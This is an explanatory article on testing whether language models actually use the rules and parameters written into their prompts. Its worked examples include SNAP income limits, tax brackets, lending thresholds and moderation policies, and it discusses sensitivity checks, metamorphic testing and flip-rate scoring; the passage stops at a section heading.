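# Testing whether language models apply explicit rules with stated parameters

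## What it means to apply a rule with stated parameters

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a written input, called the prompt. Organisations increasingly write their own rules, with fixed values, into the prompt and use the model's answer as a decision or as advice to the person who decides. The correctness of the answer is a separate question from whether it depends on the rule. Researchers have begun to test this dependence directly by changing the rule and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

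An income test for food assistance shows how the two questions can have different answers. Most US households qualify for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a food benefit, only if their gross income, meaning income before deductions, stays within a monthly limit. The US Department of Agriculture's August 2026 memorandum, *SNAP* (2026), set that limit at $2,960 for a household of three in the 48 contiguous states from 1 October. Suppose a caseworker pastes the rule into a prompt, describes a mother of two who earns $600 a week, and asks whether the household passes the gross income test. At 4.3 weeks to the month, a common conversion, her monthly income is $2,580. The model correctly answers that the household passes.

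At least three processes could have produced that answer. The model may have compared $2,580 with the $2,960 in the prompt. It may have matched the description (a parent on modest wages who applies for food assistance) to similar descriptions in its training text that end in approval, without using any limit. Or it may have used a limit from its training. The limit for the previous twelve months was $2,888, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Income Eligibility Standards*. A model whose training ended before the new figures came out could have learned only that limit or earlier ones.

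If the mother earns $680 a week instead, her monthly income is $2,924, which lies between the old limit and the new one. The processes now begin to give different answers:

| How the model reaches its answer | Income $2,580, limit in prompt $2,960 | Income $2,924, limit in prompt $2,960 | Income $2,924, limit in prompt $2,888 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares income with the limit in the prompt | pass | pass | fail |
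| Matches the applicant to a familiar type | pass | pass | pass |
| Uses $2,888 from training | pass | fail | fail |

The top row is correct in every column, but no single column distinguishes it from both other rows. Under the $2,960 limit, a model that uses the remembered figure gets the applicant on $2,924 wrong, while a model that only matches familiar types gets her right. Under the $2,888 limit, the model using the remembered figure gets her right and the one matching types gets her wrong. Telling all three rows apart requires testing the same applicant under both limits.

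A *rule* is a written instruction in the prompt that determines which verdict a case should get. A *parameter* is a value in the rule that someone can change while the rest stays fixed. Here it is the $2,960, and in other rules it may be a rate, a weight or the meaning of a symbol. The *case* is the set of facts the rule applies to, and the *verdict* is the model's answer on it, such as pass or fail, safe or unsafe, or a computed amount. The *prior* is what the model would tend to answer from its training if the rule were not in the prompt. The familiar type and the remembered $2,888 are both priors.

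Some thresholds in such a system are not parameters in this sense. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model receives an instruction, a policy and a piece of content, and returns a probability that the content violates the policy. A cut-off then turns the probability into a decision. Ordinary code can make that comparison, so an operator who moves the cut-off can be sure that the new value applies, whereas they can't be sure the model will apply a number written into the prompt.

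### Why a high score on a fixed rule is weak evidence

Evaluators usually run a system of this kind on cases with known answers and count how many it gets right. A model that ignores the rule and answers from its prior will be wrong only where the rule and the prior disagree. Its accuracy is one minus the share of those cases in the test set, so it can be very high when they are rare.

Only households of three with incomes between $2,888 and $2,960 get a different verdict under the new limit. If 20 of 1,000 test households fall in that $72 band (an invented figure, for illustration), a model that applies the remembered limit and never uses the one in the prompt scores 98%, even though it is wrong about every household whose verdict the revision changed.

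*Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) makes the general form of this argument, that accuracy cannot distinguish a correct verdict that needed the rule from one that did not. The paper audits compliance verdicts by deleting, swapping or negating the rule behind them.

How a model arrives at a right answer matters because the rule may change. The SNAP limits change every October, and the operator of a system usually puts the rule in the prompt so that it can be changed. The model's method may matter less if the rule stays the same and new cases resemble the test cases. When the rule does change, an unchanged verdict counts against the model only if the change should have altered it. A household with $900 a month passes under either limit, so a model that applies the rule perfectly will give it the same verdict both times.

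### Four steps in applying a rule

Applying even a simple rule faithfully involves several operations, and a model can fail at any of them.

To apply a rule, a model must read it as written. The federal regulation eCFR's *Income and deductions* requires households without an elderly or disabled member to meet both a gross income standard and a net income standard, where net income is what remains after allowable deductions. A model that treats "both" as "either" will pass households that should fail, even if its arithmetic is correct.

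The model has to select the clause that applies. Under the same regulation, households with an elderly or disabled member must meet only the net test, and households that qualify through certain other routes must meet neither test. The limits also vary by place: for three people, the gross limit is $3,700 in Alaska and $3,404 in Hawaii. In a different setting, Li, Zhao and Xiao's *LPG* (2026) makes this step visible by requiring a guardrail (a model that screens content against a written policy) to return the numbers of the violated policy items with any verdict of "unsafe".

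It has to use the stated value, $2,960, and not a figure from training or from a neighbouring row of the table.

Finally, the model has to carry out the steps. One of these is converting a weekly wage into a monthly income, and the rule for doing so has its own parameter. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Income conversion*, eligibility workers multiply weekly amounts by 4.3, though federal rules also permit other methods, according to the anti-hunger organisation FRAC. A model that multiplies $680 by 4 instead gets $2,720 and passes the household under both the old limit and the new one. Judged only by its verdicts, the model appears to ignore the limit, although it compared the limit correctly with a miscalculated income.

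### Formatting instructions and explanations

A rule, in the sense used here, is conditional, so what it requires depends on the facts of the case. An income limit is one example, and a reply of "pass" doesn't show whether the model used the limit. Much of what people ask of language models in a prompt is not a rule in this sense. "Answer in one word" applies to every case in the same way, and anyone can check compliance by looking at the reply. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Beyond Instruction Following*, where they define an inferential rule as abstract, conditional and able to be filled in with the details of a case.

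*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examines a scoring rule for question answering that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining to answer earns a stated amount *t* between 0 and 1. If the model's probability of being correct is *p*, answering earns *p* on average and abstaining earns *t*, so the model should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. For example, a model that is 60% sure should abstain when *t* is 0.75 but answer when *t* is 0.5.

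Moon argues that compliance here has three requirements: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. The income test does not require such an estimate, because the prompt states the wage. A formatting instruction that limits the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" makes abstention available and can by itself increase the number of abstentions, regardless of *t*. Frequent abstention is therefore not evidence that the model is applying the threshold.

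Researchers call a model's explanation *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, whereas faithful rule application concerns whether the verdict depends on the rule in the way it should. Neither guarantees the other. A model could pass every low-wage parent and correctly add that $2,924 is below the $2,960 limit, even though it would have given the same verdict with a limit of $2,888. Or its verdicts might track the limit exactly while its written explanation is mostly about the number of children. Sadhu and colleagues note that a test of the verdict alone needs no explanation, so it also works on safety classifiers that return only a label.

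### Where models work from written rules

Compliance checking is the most direct use, and Sadhu and colleagues describe such systems as already in production. States are also adopting AI for public benefits. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Florida lawmakers included an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in the state's 2027 budget. Michigan uses an AI case reader to help verify eligibility and payments, although staff remain responsible for all case decisions, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). If the eligibility limit rises but a system's verdicts don't change, newly eligible households will be refused. The agency may not notice. Federal law now makes states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits based on their payment error rate, but wrongful rejections do not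 count toward that rate, as States Newsroom notes, citing the Brookings Institution.

Companies have similar checks for their own software. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a system that checks the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) against rules an operator can edit, including how long to keep data and which region to store it in. If a company shortens the retention period but the system keeps approving the old one, data will stay on the company's servers longer than the new rule allows.

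In content moderation, the parameter is often a definition. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced models that interpret a policy supplied by the developer at the time of use, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that developers can change the policy as needed. The prompt template in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) also accepts a custom policy, and uses a default list of harms if the operator supplies neither a policy nor a list. Other moderation models come with a fixed list from training. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes how to override the built-in categories of one of these, Llama Guard 4, with the policy of the social network Bluesky. The built-in list may well act as a prior. If a platform narrows its definition of graphic violence and the model's verdicts do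 not change, the model keeps flagging posts that the platform now permits, and the labels on those posts look the same as correct ones.

Developers and researchers also use models to grade other models. Moon had one model follow a written template to sort other models' replies into correct, wrong and not attempted. The judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) decide whether an agent behaved safely under a written policy that has strict and lenient versions. If an evaluator decides that half-right answers no longer count as correct but the grader keeps accepting them, the published scores will be labeled with the new standard but measure the old one, and any model ranking based on those scores will have the same error.

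Customer-service agents work from text of the same kind. A retailer's prompt might allow refunds within 30 days of purchase. If the retailer cuts the period to 14 days and the agent still approves a request on day 20, the company pays for a refund it did not offer. If the retailer extends the period to 60 days and the agent still refuses a request on day 40, the customer loses a refund the policy promised. A model that only advises staff poses a similar risk. The nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic are developing a tool that answers caseworkers' questions about SNAP policy and leaves the eligibility decision to them, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026). If a fluent answer gives last year's limit, the caseworker may well apply it.

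In all of these examples the model *ignores the parameter*, meaning that its verdict stays the same when the stated value changes in a way that should alter it. The opposite failure is *rigid following*, in which the model applies the rule literally where most people would make an exception. For example, it might refuse a refund on day 15 to a customer who spent the previous two weeks in hospital.

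## How a sensitivity check is built and scored

A sensitivity check gives a model the same case under two versions of a rule and compares the verdicts. V(*r*, *θ*, *c*) denotes the verdict, where *r* is the wording of the rule, *θ* (theta) is the value of its parameter and *c* is the case. In the food assistance example, *r* is the gross income test, *θ* is $2,960 and *c* is a household of three with an income of $2,924 a month. The check changes *r* or *θ* but not *c*, so any difference between the verdicts must come from that change or from random variation in the model's output. An ordinary accuracy test instead varies *c* under a fixed rule.

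### Editing the rule

Testers can edit a rule in several ways, and some edits determine the second verdict much more clearly than others.

| Edit | What a faithful model must do | Where the required verdict is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | Nothing definite, since no rule remains to apply | Almost everywhere |
| Replace it with another rule | Give the verdict that the new rule requires | Where the new rule does not cover the case |
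| Negate it | Reverse each verdict that depended on the negated duty | Where the rule contains several duties |
| Shift one parameter | Change the verdict on cases between the old and new values, and on no others | Where another clause also bears on the case |
| Sweep a parameter over many values | Change the verdict once, at the case's own value | Where the parameter appears in more than one clause |
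| Reword without changing content | Keep every verdict | Where the new wording may alter the rule's force |

Deleting the rule is the simplest edit, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Sadhu and colleagues leave the rule field empty and ask for a verdict as before. A changed verdict shows that the rule made a difference, but an unchanged one is ambiguous, because a model may compare income with the limit when it has one and fall back on its prior when it does not. For example, both methods lead to a pass for a household with an income of $2,580.

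The replacement rule is the most common rule from a different regulatory domain, which is chosen at random. A case about consent to data processing might therefore be paired with a rule about academic integrity. The answer format allows only "compliant" or "non-compliant", and neither is clearly right when the rule has nothing to do with the case. Replacing a limit on data retention with a shorter one would avoid this ambiguity.

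Sadhu and colleagues negate a rule by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not", leaving "may", "can" and "should" as they are. They exclude rules without a mandatory verb, which removes every case in some of their 20 domains. Even when a rule can be negated this way, the correct verdict may not change. Suppose a company must keep records and must report breaches. If it keeps records but doesn't report a breach, it violates the rule. It also violates the negated rule, which forbids both acts, because it keeps records. A model that applies both rules correctly therefore gives the same verdict twice. For this reason, Sadhu and colleagues treat a flipped verdict as a sign that the verdict depends on the rule, but don't claim that the law would require the flip.

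Shifting a parameter avoids most of this, because the tester can usually calculate the new verdict. A sweep also shows which value the model is using. For example, the mother who earns $680 a week earns $2,924 a month at 4.3 weeks per month. As the limit in the prompt rises, a model that applies the rule correctly switches from fail to pass at $2,924. A model that multiplies by 4 switches at $2,720, and one that relies on a remembered limit never switches. A single shift from $2,888 to $2,960 changes neither faulty model's verdict, so it can't distinguish between them. A full sweep needs one run for every value, but if the verdict switches only once, the tester can find the switching point among 1,000 values in about ten runs by halving the interval each time.

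Rewording a rule can change what it requires. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* treats "must not" and "is prohibited from" as equivalent, but counts a change from "must not" to "should avoid" as weakening the rule. Three annotators compared the original and reworded policies on six properties, including scope, exceptions and what the policies require when the evidence is unclear. A pair counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six properties unchanged.

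### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers developed this kind of test for programs that lack a practical *test oracle*, a way of telling whether an output is correct. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking by hand that no shorter route exists is impractical. But if every link can be travelled in both directions and is the same length each way, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program returns two different distances, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct distance.

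They called the method metamorphic testing because new test cases evolve from old ones. The old ones can include cases the program got right, which testers had tended to set aside as uninformative. In another of their examples, a program searches for the number 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly returns position 6. But whenever the program moves to the right-hand half of a list, it skips one element too many. Searching for 18 and 40, the neighbours of 25, exposes this fault because the program reports that neither is in the list.

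The property that links the outputs is a *metamorphic relation*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

R<sub>i</sub>(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R<sub>o</sub>(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If the inputs x₁ and x₂ satisfy relation R<sub>i</sub>, their outputs must satisfy relation R<sub>o</sub>. For the route program, R<sub>i</sub> is "x₂ is x₁ with start and destination swapped" and R<sub>o</sub> is "the distances are equal". *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines such a relation as a necessary condition for correctness. A violation indicates a fault, but a program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong.

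### Relations for tax software

This last point matters for tax software because testers rarely have a large set of correct answers. Working out the right tax for one person takes legal and accounting expertise, and real returns are private. In *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025) describe avoiding this problem by comparing taxpayers with one another. They relate this method to the common-law principle that similar cases should get similar rulings. They and their co-workers derived 33 relations from US tax documents. One is that a blind taxpayer must do at least as well as an otherwise identical sighted one, because blind people get a larger deduction. Another is that a married couple with an income of up to $56,844, a limit for the earned income tax credit (a benefit for lower-income workers),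 must do at least as well as a similar couple above that limit.

*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) presents a tool that generated tens of thousands of random taxpayers from relations of this kind and ran them through OpenTaxSolver, an open-source tax program. The tests revealed three types of failure. First, the program lacked some eligibility conditions, such as the one that denied the earned income credit to married people who filed separately. Second, it violated some relations when the computed return was close to zero. Third, an updated version that let users choose an option explicitly failed in unusual cases.

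An obvious relation for income tax is that more income should not lower the tax. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, show that checking this relation can miss serious errors. In their system, language models write tax programs from official publications, and one of the models devises tests for the code. In their example, a single person pays 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on income from there to $47,150, so someone with $20,000 owes $1,160 plus $1,008, or $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything returns $2,400, but it passes the test at every income because its tax never falls as income rises.

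Their *threshold-jump test* catches the flat tax by comparing rates of increase. It uses three incomes around a bracket boundary. For a boundary at $40,525, where the rate rises from 12% to 22%, the incomes are $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. Let F be the tax. The test computes two average rates from the same starting point:

R₁ = (F(40,525) − F(35,000)) / 5,525 = 0.12

R₂ = (F(48,000) − F(35,000)) / 13,000 ≈ 0.178

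The second rate is higher because $7,475 of the added income falls in the 22% bracket. A program passes if R₂ is greater than R₁, and a flat tax fails because its two rates are equal. The rate on each additional dollar jumps at the boundary, but the total tax rises continuously. The same paper also offers a formal relation that requires two average rates to differ by less than 0.12. A flat tax would satisfy that relation because its two rates are equal.

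Even the threshold-jump test checks only direction. If a program wrongly put the boundary at $42,000, R₁ would still be 0.12 and R₂ would be about 0.166, so the program would pass. Detecting the error requires testing incomes closer to the boundary. Between $40,600 and $41,000, for example, the tax should rise by 22 cents for each extra dollar of income, but this program would add only 12 cents.

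An education credit in the same paper shows that the same edit can require a large change in the answer, a small one or none. The credit covers all of the first $2,000 of expenses, a quarter of the next $2,000, and nothing beyond that. Another $1,000 of expenses therefore raises the credit by $1,000 for a student who has spent $1,000, by $250 for one who has spent $2,000, and by nothing for one who has spent $4,000. A test that checked only whether the credit fell could pass a program that got all three amounts wrong.

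### From programs to language models

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought these ideas to language processing with a method called CheckList. They credit metamorphic testing for two of its three test types. An invariance test changes something that should not matter. For example, replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should leave the predicted sentiment unchanged. A directional expectation test changes something whose effect has a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to such a tweet should not make the sentiment more positive, and a model failed if its sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. Google's commercial service at the time failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's. The scores are of historical interest because the systems date from 2019, but later studies of language models still use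 both test types.

Most of that work involves editing the text that the model processes. Cho and colleagues split a model's input into an instruction and a text, and change only the text. They ran about 560,000 tests on three models this way, and an average of 18% failed. They consider editing the instruction a separate topic. A sensitivity check edits the instruction, which contains the rule, and leaves the text, which is the case, unchanged.

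Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs because the tester lacks the correct answer for each input. With an income limit, the tester can get the correct answer from a line of ordinary code that compares $2,924 with $2,960, and compares two verdicts to find out whether the verdict depends on the limit. No such line of code exists for a rule against "graphic violence", so there the comparison also makes up for the missing answer. People may find it easier to agree that a narrower definition should allow some posts that were prohibited before than to agree on the verdict for each post.

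### Ten applicants and two limits

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose monthly income is at least $2,000, then raises the minimum to $2,300. Ten test applicants have monthly incomes from $1,700 to $2,600 in steps of $100.

| Incomes | Applicants | Limit $2,000 | Limit $2,300 | Required change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,700 to $1,900 | 3 | refuse | refuse | none |
| $2,000 to $2,200 | 3 | approve | refuse | flip |
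| $2,300 to $2,600 | 4 | approve | approve | none |

Exactly three of the ten verdicts must flip. A model that ignores the new limit still gets the other seven right and scores 70%. A comparison of five invented models shows that the overall flip rate is no better a measure than accuracy. The first four models apply the $2,000 limit correctly before the change.

| Model | Correct under new limit | Verdicts flipped | Required flips made | Forbidden flips made |
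|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies $2,300 | 100% | 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| Keeps applying $2,000 | 70% | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| Refuses everyone after the edit | 60% | 7 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 |
| Lowers the limit to $1,700 | 40% | 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 7 |
| Reads "at or above" as "above" | 90% | 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 |

Three of the five models flip three verdicts each, but only one flips the right three. Counting only required flips would give full marks to the model that refuses everyone. Counting required and forbidden flips separately distinguishes all five.

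The last model follows the change of limit perfectly but gets the boundary wrong under both limits. It refuses the applicant on $2,000 before and after the change, so a required flip is missing even though the second verdict is correct. Flip scores are therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy under the original rule. Including applicants exactly on the limit helps reveal this kind of error.

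Raising the limit can only turn approvals into refusals, so this is a directional test. The model that lowers the limit fails it because all its flips go the wrong way. But checking direction alone is not enough. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* reports a directional ratio, the share of flips that go the expected way. The model that refuses everyone would score 100% on that ratio, since all seven of its flips run from approve to refuse. Moving the limit back down from $2,300 to $2,000 helps because the required flips then run from refuse to approve, and a model that treats any edit as a reason to refuse makes none of them.

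Combining the two counts into one number brings back the original problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this for models that grade text in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They score a judge on invariance, the share of verdicts that stay the same under edits that should not matter, and on sensitivity, the share that change under edits that should. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, and one that changes it after every edit scores the reverse. An equally weighted average gives both judges 0.5, although neither judge's verdicts depend on what the edit changed. The seven judges in their study averaged 0.945 on invariance and 0.319 on sensitivity, so a test of invariance alone would have made them look reliable.

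A judge that changes its verdict easily will tend to make more flips of both kinds, so comparing judges at their default settings is misleading. The researchers instead ask each judge for a graded score and apply the cut-off themselves, which lets them compare sensitivity between judges at the same level of invariance.

The choice of cases affects all these figures. If the ten applicants had incomes from $1,000 to $10,000 in steps of $1,000, only the one with $2,000 would have to flip, and a model that ignored the change would score 90%. Its score for required flips would depend on that one applicant. Steps of $10 from $2,000 to $2,290 would give 30 applicants who must flip. The tester also needs applicants on both sides of that range. Without them, no flip would be forbidden, and the model that refuses everyone would appear to make no mistakes.

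### Correcting for jitter and answer bias

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most probable next word each time, reduces this variation but may not remove it. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to differences in software and hardware. Some verdicts will therefore flip in a sensitivity check even if the edit has no effect.

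*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* measures how often a judge's verdict changes without any change to the prompt. It runs the identical prompt three times and counts the pairs of runs that disagree. If a judge answers safe, safe and unsafe, two of the three pairs disagree. The paper subtracts the average disagreement rate from the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change under equivalent rewordings, to get the excess flip rate. For GPT-5.4-mini, equivalent rewordings changed 7% to 9% of verdicts, among the higher raw rates in the study. But identical reruns disagreed 6.8% of the time, and the excess of 1.1 percentage points was too small to distinguish from zero.

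Jitter can also raise a model's score. If 7% of a model's verdicts vary at random, it will make roughly 7% of the required flips without using the new limit. The correction should therefore apply to required flips as well as forbidden ones. Measuring jitter separately for each group is safer, since verdicts on borderline cases may vary more than average.

Answer bias calls for a different comparison. A model that approves almost everyone cannot flip often, whatever the tester does to the rule. Let *p* be the share of cases that a model calls compliant under the original rule and *q* the share under the edited rule. If the second verdict had no connection with the first, a flip could arise in two ways. The model could answer compliant and then non-compliant, with probability p(1 − q), or the reverse, with probability q(1 − p). The flip rate expected by chance is the sum:

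p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The chance rate is 0.5 when a model gives each answer half the time. Sadhu and colleagues calculate it for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that they adapted to regulatory rules. It answered "compliant" in 98.5% of cases under the original rules and 99.6% under the edited ones, so the chance rate is 0.985 × 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.015, or about 0.019. The classifier flipped 1.3% of its verdicts, which is about 0.6 percentage points below chance. Comparing it with 50% would have made the classifier look extremely insensitive. To test whether the remaining gap could be luck, they shuffled the verdicts under the edited rules among cases from the same domain 10,000 times and recalculated the flip rate each time. The observed rate was still significantly lower.

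A flip rate below chance doesn't show that a model ignores the rule, though. In the lending example, a faithful model approves 70% of applicants under the old limit and 40% under the new one. The chance rate is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, but the faithful model flips only 30% of its verdicts because both sets of verdicts depend on the same incomes. The formula shows how much bias limits a model's flips, but the tester still needs the separate counts to know whether the model made the right ones.

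None of these corrections helps if the edit never reaches the model. Sadhu and colleagues note that their standard prompt cut the rule off after 300 characters. If the operative clause came later, the verdict might have stayed the same simply because the model never received that clause.

### Deciding which way a verdict should move

Arithmetic determines which answers should flip when an income limit changes, but for a policy on unsafe conduct, someone has to judge which answers should flip. If a language model makes that judgment and disagrees with the model under test, either one may be wrong. If they agree, they may both be making the same error.

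The 2026 study by Chen and colleagues gives this decision to human annotators. The models under test judge whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, and the edits widen or strengthen the claim while the criterion stays fixed. A model from one family writes each edit, a model from a second family checks that it changed only what it should, and the models under test come from a third family. Annotators see the two sentences without knowing which one is the edit, what type of edit it is or any model's output about it. They decide whether the second sentence claims more than the evidence supports. The researchers set a minimum agreement of 0.75 before collecting any data and excluded types of edit that fell below it.

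Three annotators each labeled all 478 items, and pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. A majority of the annotators confirmed the intended direction for 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict. Without these labels, a judge that kept its verdict on the other 42 could have been marked wrong when it may have been right.

The edits that were supposed to change nothing caused more trouble. The model that wrote them lengthened sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but make a claim stronger. Annotators found that the claim had changed in about two-thirds of a first batch of 46 lengthened sentences. A filter that rejected such phrases reduced the share to about 11%. But the annotators still disagreed too often about whether added detail changes a claim, so the researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening. Cho and colleagues had a similar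 problem on a larger scale. They examined 937 apparent failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults.

The same protocol could work for rules. Annotators would read one case with two versions of a policy, in random order, and give the verdict each version requires. Their answers would identify required and forbidden flips, as arithmetic does for the ten applicants.

### When a parameter can move verdicts both ways

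A directional test works only if raising the parameter can never push a verdict in the other direction. Many real rules don't meet this condition. Suppose the lender offers a special loan only to people whose income is at or above the limit but no more than $300 above it. With a limit of $2,000, it approves incomes from $2,000 to $2,300, and with a limit of $2,300, it approves incomes from $2,300 to $2,600. Raising the limit means that applicants on $2,000, $2,100 and $2,200 lose their approval, and those on $2,400, $2,500 and $2,600 gain it. A test that counted only new refusals as correct would mark the three new approvals as errors.

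Tax credits that first grow and later shrink as income rises cause a similar problem. The earned income credit grows with earnings (the phase-in), levels off, then declines (the phase-out). It is refundable, so people can receive it even if they owe no tax. Suppose such a credit pays 40 cents per dollar earned up to $10,000 (invented figures) and the person owes no other tax. Someone who earns $6,000 receives $2,400, and someone who earns $8,000 receives $3,200, so the second person has more income and a lower net tax. The relation that more income should not lower tax holds for the tax brackets on their own, but it fails for the final bill during the phase-in. It holds again during the phase-out, because a shrinking credit raises the net tax, but the expectation that higher earnings bring a larger credit fails there.

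Interacting clauses can also cancel a flip that the parameter alone would require. A household with an income of $2,924 that newly passes the SNAP gross test still fails overall if its net income is too high. The new limit should make no difference to a household with an elderly member, which need not meet the gross test. Deductions with a minimum work the same way. Taxpayers can deduct only the medical expenses that exceed 7.5% of their adjusted gross income, which is $3,000 for someone with an adjusted gross income of $40,000. An increase in expenses from $1,000 to $2,000 should not change that person's tax.

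Testers can handle some of these cases by limiting the relation, as with the earned income credit, where it covers only married couples who file jointly. A more general solution is to program the whole rule and calculate the verdict on every case under both versions. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues did this to score the tax programs their system produced. They wrote reference code for the 2021 tax year and checked it most heavily at bracket boundaries, at caps and at the points where credits start to grow or shrink. For the special loan, a few lines of code would list all six required flips and their directions.

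## Audits that delete, swap or negate the rule

For rules that ordinary code cannot apply, such as a data protection law or a platform's harassment policy, researchers have mostly used the cruder edits of deleting, swapping or negating the rule. Sadhu and colleagues made all three edits in 20 domains, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the US health privacy law HIPAA, money-laundering rules and the policies of Google, Reddit and X.

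The cases come from OmniCompliance-100K, whose labels are based on regulatory enforcement texts. The researchers drew 200 cases from every domain except one, which had only 146, for a total of 3,946. Half of each domain's cases were compliant and half in violation where the domain had enough of both. The researchers asked the models whether each scenario complied with the stated rule, and required one-word answers from the general-purpose models. The reported number of runs implies that only about 1,060 cases had a rule with a "must" or "shall" to negate.

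The researchers tested four general-purpose models and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. All five are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy after deletion | Flipped by deletion | Flipped by swap | Flipped by negation | All edits pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
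| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Even a model that applied every rule perfectly would have a low flip rate after deletion on these cases, so these figures do not establish that the four models' verdicts hardly depend on the rule. Sadhu and colleagues compare the general-purpose models' flip rates with the roughly 50% that chance would produce. But deletion could not have flipped nearly that many verdicts in models that are about 90% accurate both with and without the rule. Without the rule, Llama-3.3-70B was right in 87.5% of cases. If it had been right in every case with the rule, deletion would have changed 12.5% of its verdicts. It changed 6.1%. For the other three general-purpose models, the same calculation gives 8.4% to 9.3%, against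 observed rates of 5.2% to 7.6%.

Deleting the rule made 94 of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts wrong, but the model's flip rate implies that deletion also corrected about 110 wrong ones. Each model judged each version of a case only once, so an unknown share of these flips may be random variation.

The swap results are more informative. A company that mishandles personal data has not broken a rule about academic integrity, so a model that applied the new rule literally would probably call most of the violating cases compliant after the swap. That would flip close to half of all verdicts, but the general-purpose models flipped only 8% to 12%. They seem to have judged whether the scenario sounded like a violation of some rule. This evidence is inconclusive, because a model with no way to reject an irrelevant rule may reasonably assume that the user wants to know whether the conduct was wrong.

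If the models applied the obligations as written, negating them should have changed more verdicts than it did. This is weak evidence that the models did not apply them, because a case can violate both a rule and its negation, and because the 300-character cut can remove the only "must", leaving the original and negated prompts identical. After swaps and negations, the general-purpose models' accuracy against the original labels fell to between 79.5% and 89.7%. The fall is not a count of errors, because nobody determined which verdict the edited rule required.

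### Cases that give the answer away

Models can do well without the rule because the wording of the scenarios often reveals the label. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested this on the same collection of cases. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random violating case as more suspect than a random compliant one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A program that only weighs which words occur, with no access to the rule, reached 0.93. A sentiment measure they had derived from film reviews reached 0.91.

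The original case files include a field for the outcome, such as a fine for privacy violations, but the researchers removed it before these tests. Removing it barely affected their own detector, whose AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.952, because the description of what the company did was enough. Four of the seven public compliance benchmarks they examined had the same problem so badly that the researchers considered them unusable for testing whether a detector reads the rule.

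Llama Guard 3 failed differently. It classified nearly every case as compliant and scored 51%, because about half of the cases were compliant. Sadhu and colleagues had replaced the 14 fixed categories of harmful content in its usual prompt with a single category containing the regulatory rule, so the result concerns an improvised use of the classifier, as they acknowledge. Its cut-off may also explain part of the failure. In the detector audit, a smaller version of Llama Guard 3 flagged few regulatory violations at its default cut-off, but did much better after the researchers reset the cut-off using ten labelled pairs of cases.

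Flip rates also varied by domain, with little pattern. The highest was 26.5%, for Mistral-7B on cybersecurity cases, and no other model came close in that domain. The researchers tested whether five features of the rule texts predicted the flip rate in each domain. After correction for multiple tests, only grammatical complexity did, and more complex rules went with more flips. The five features together were not a statistically significant predictor of flip rates.

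### Cases selected because deletion changed the verdict

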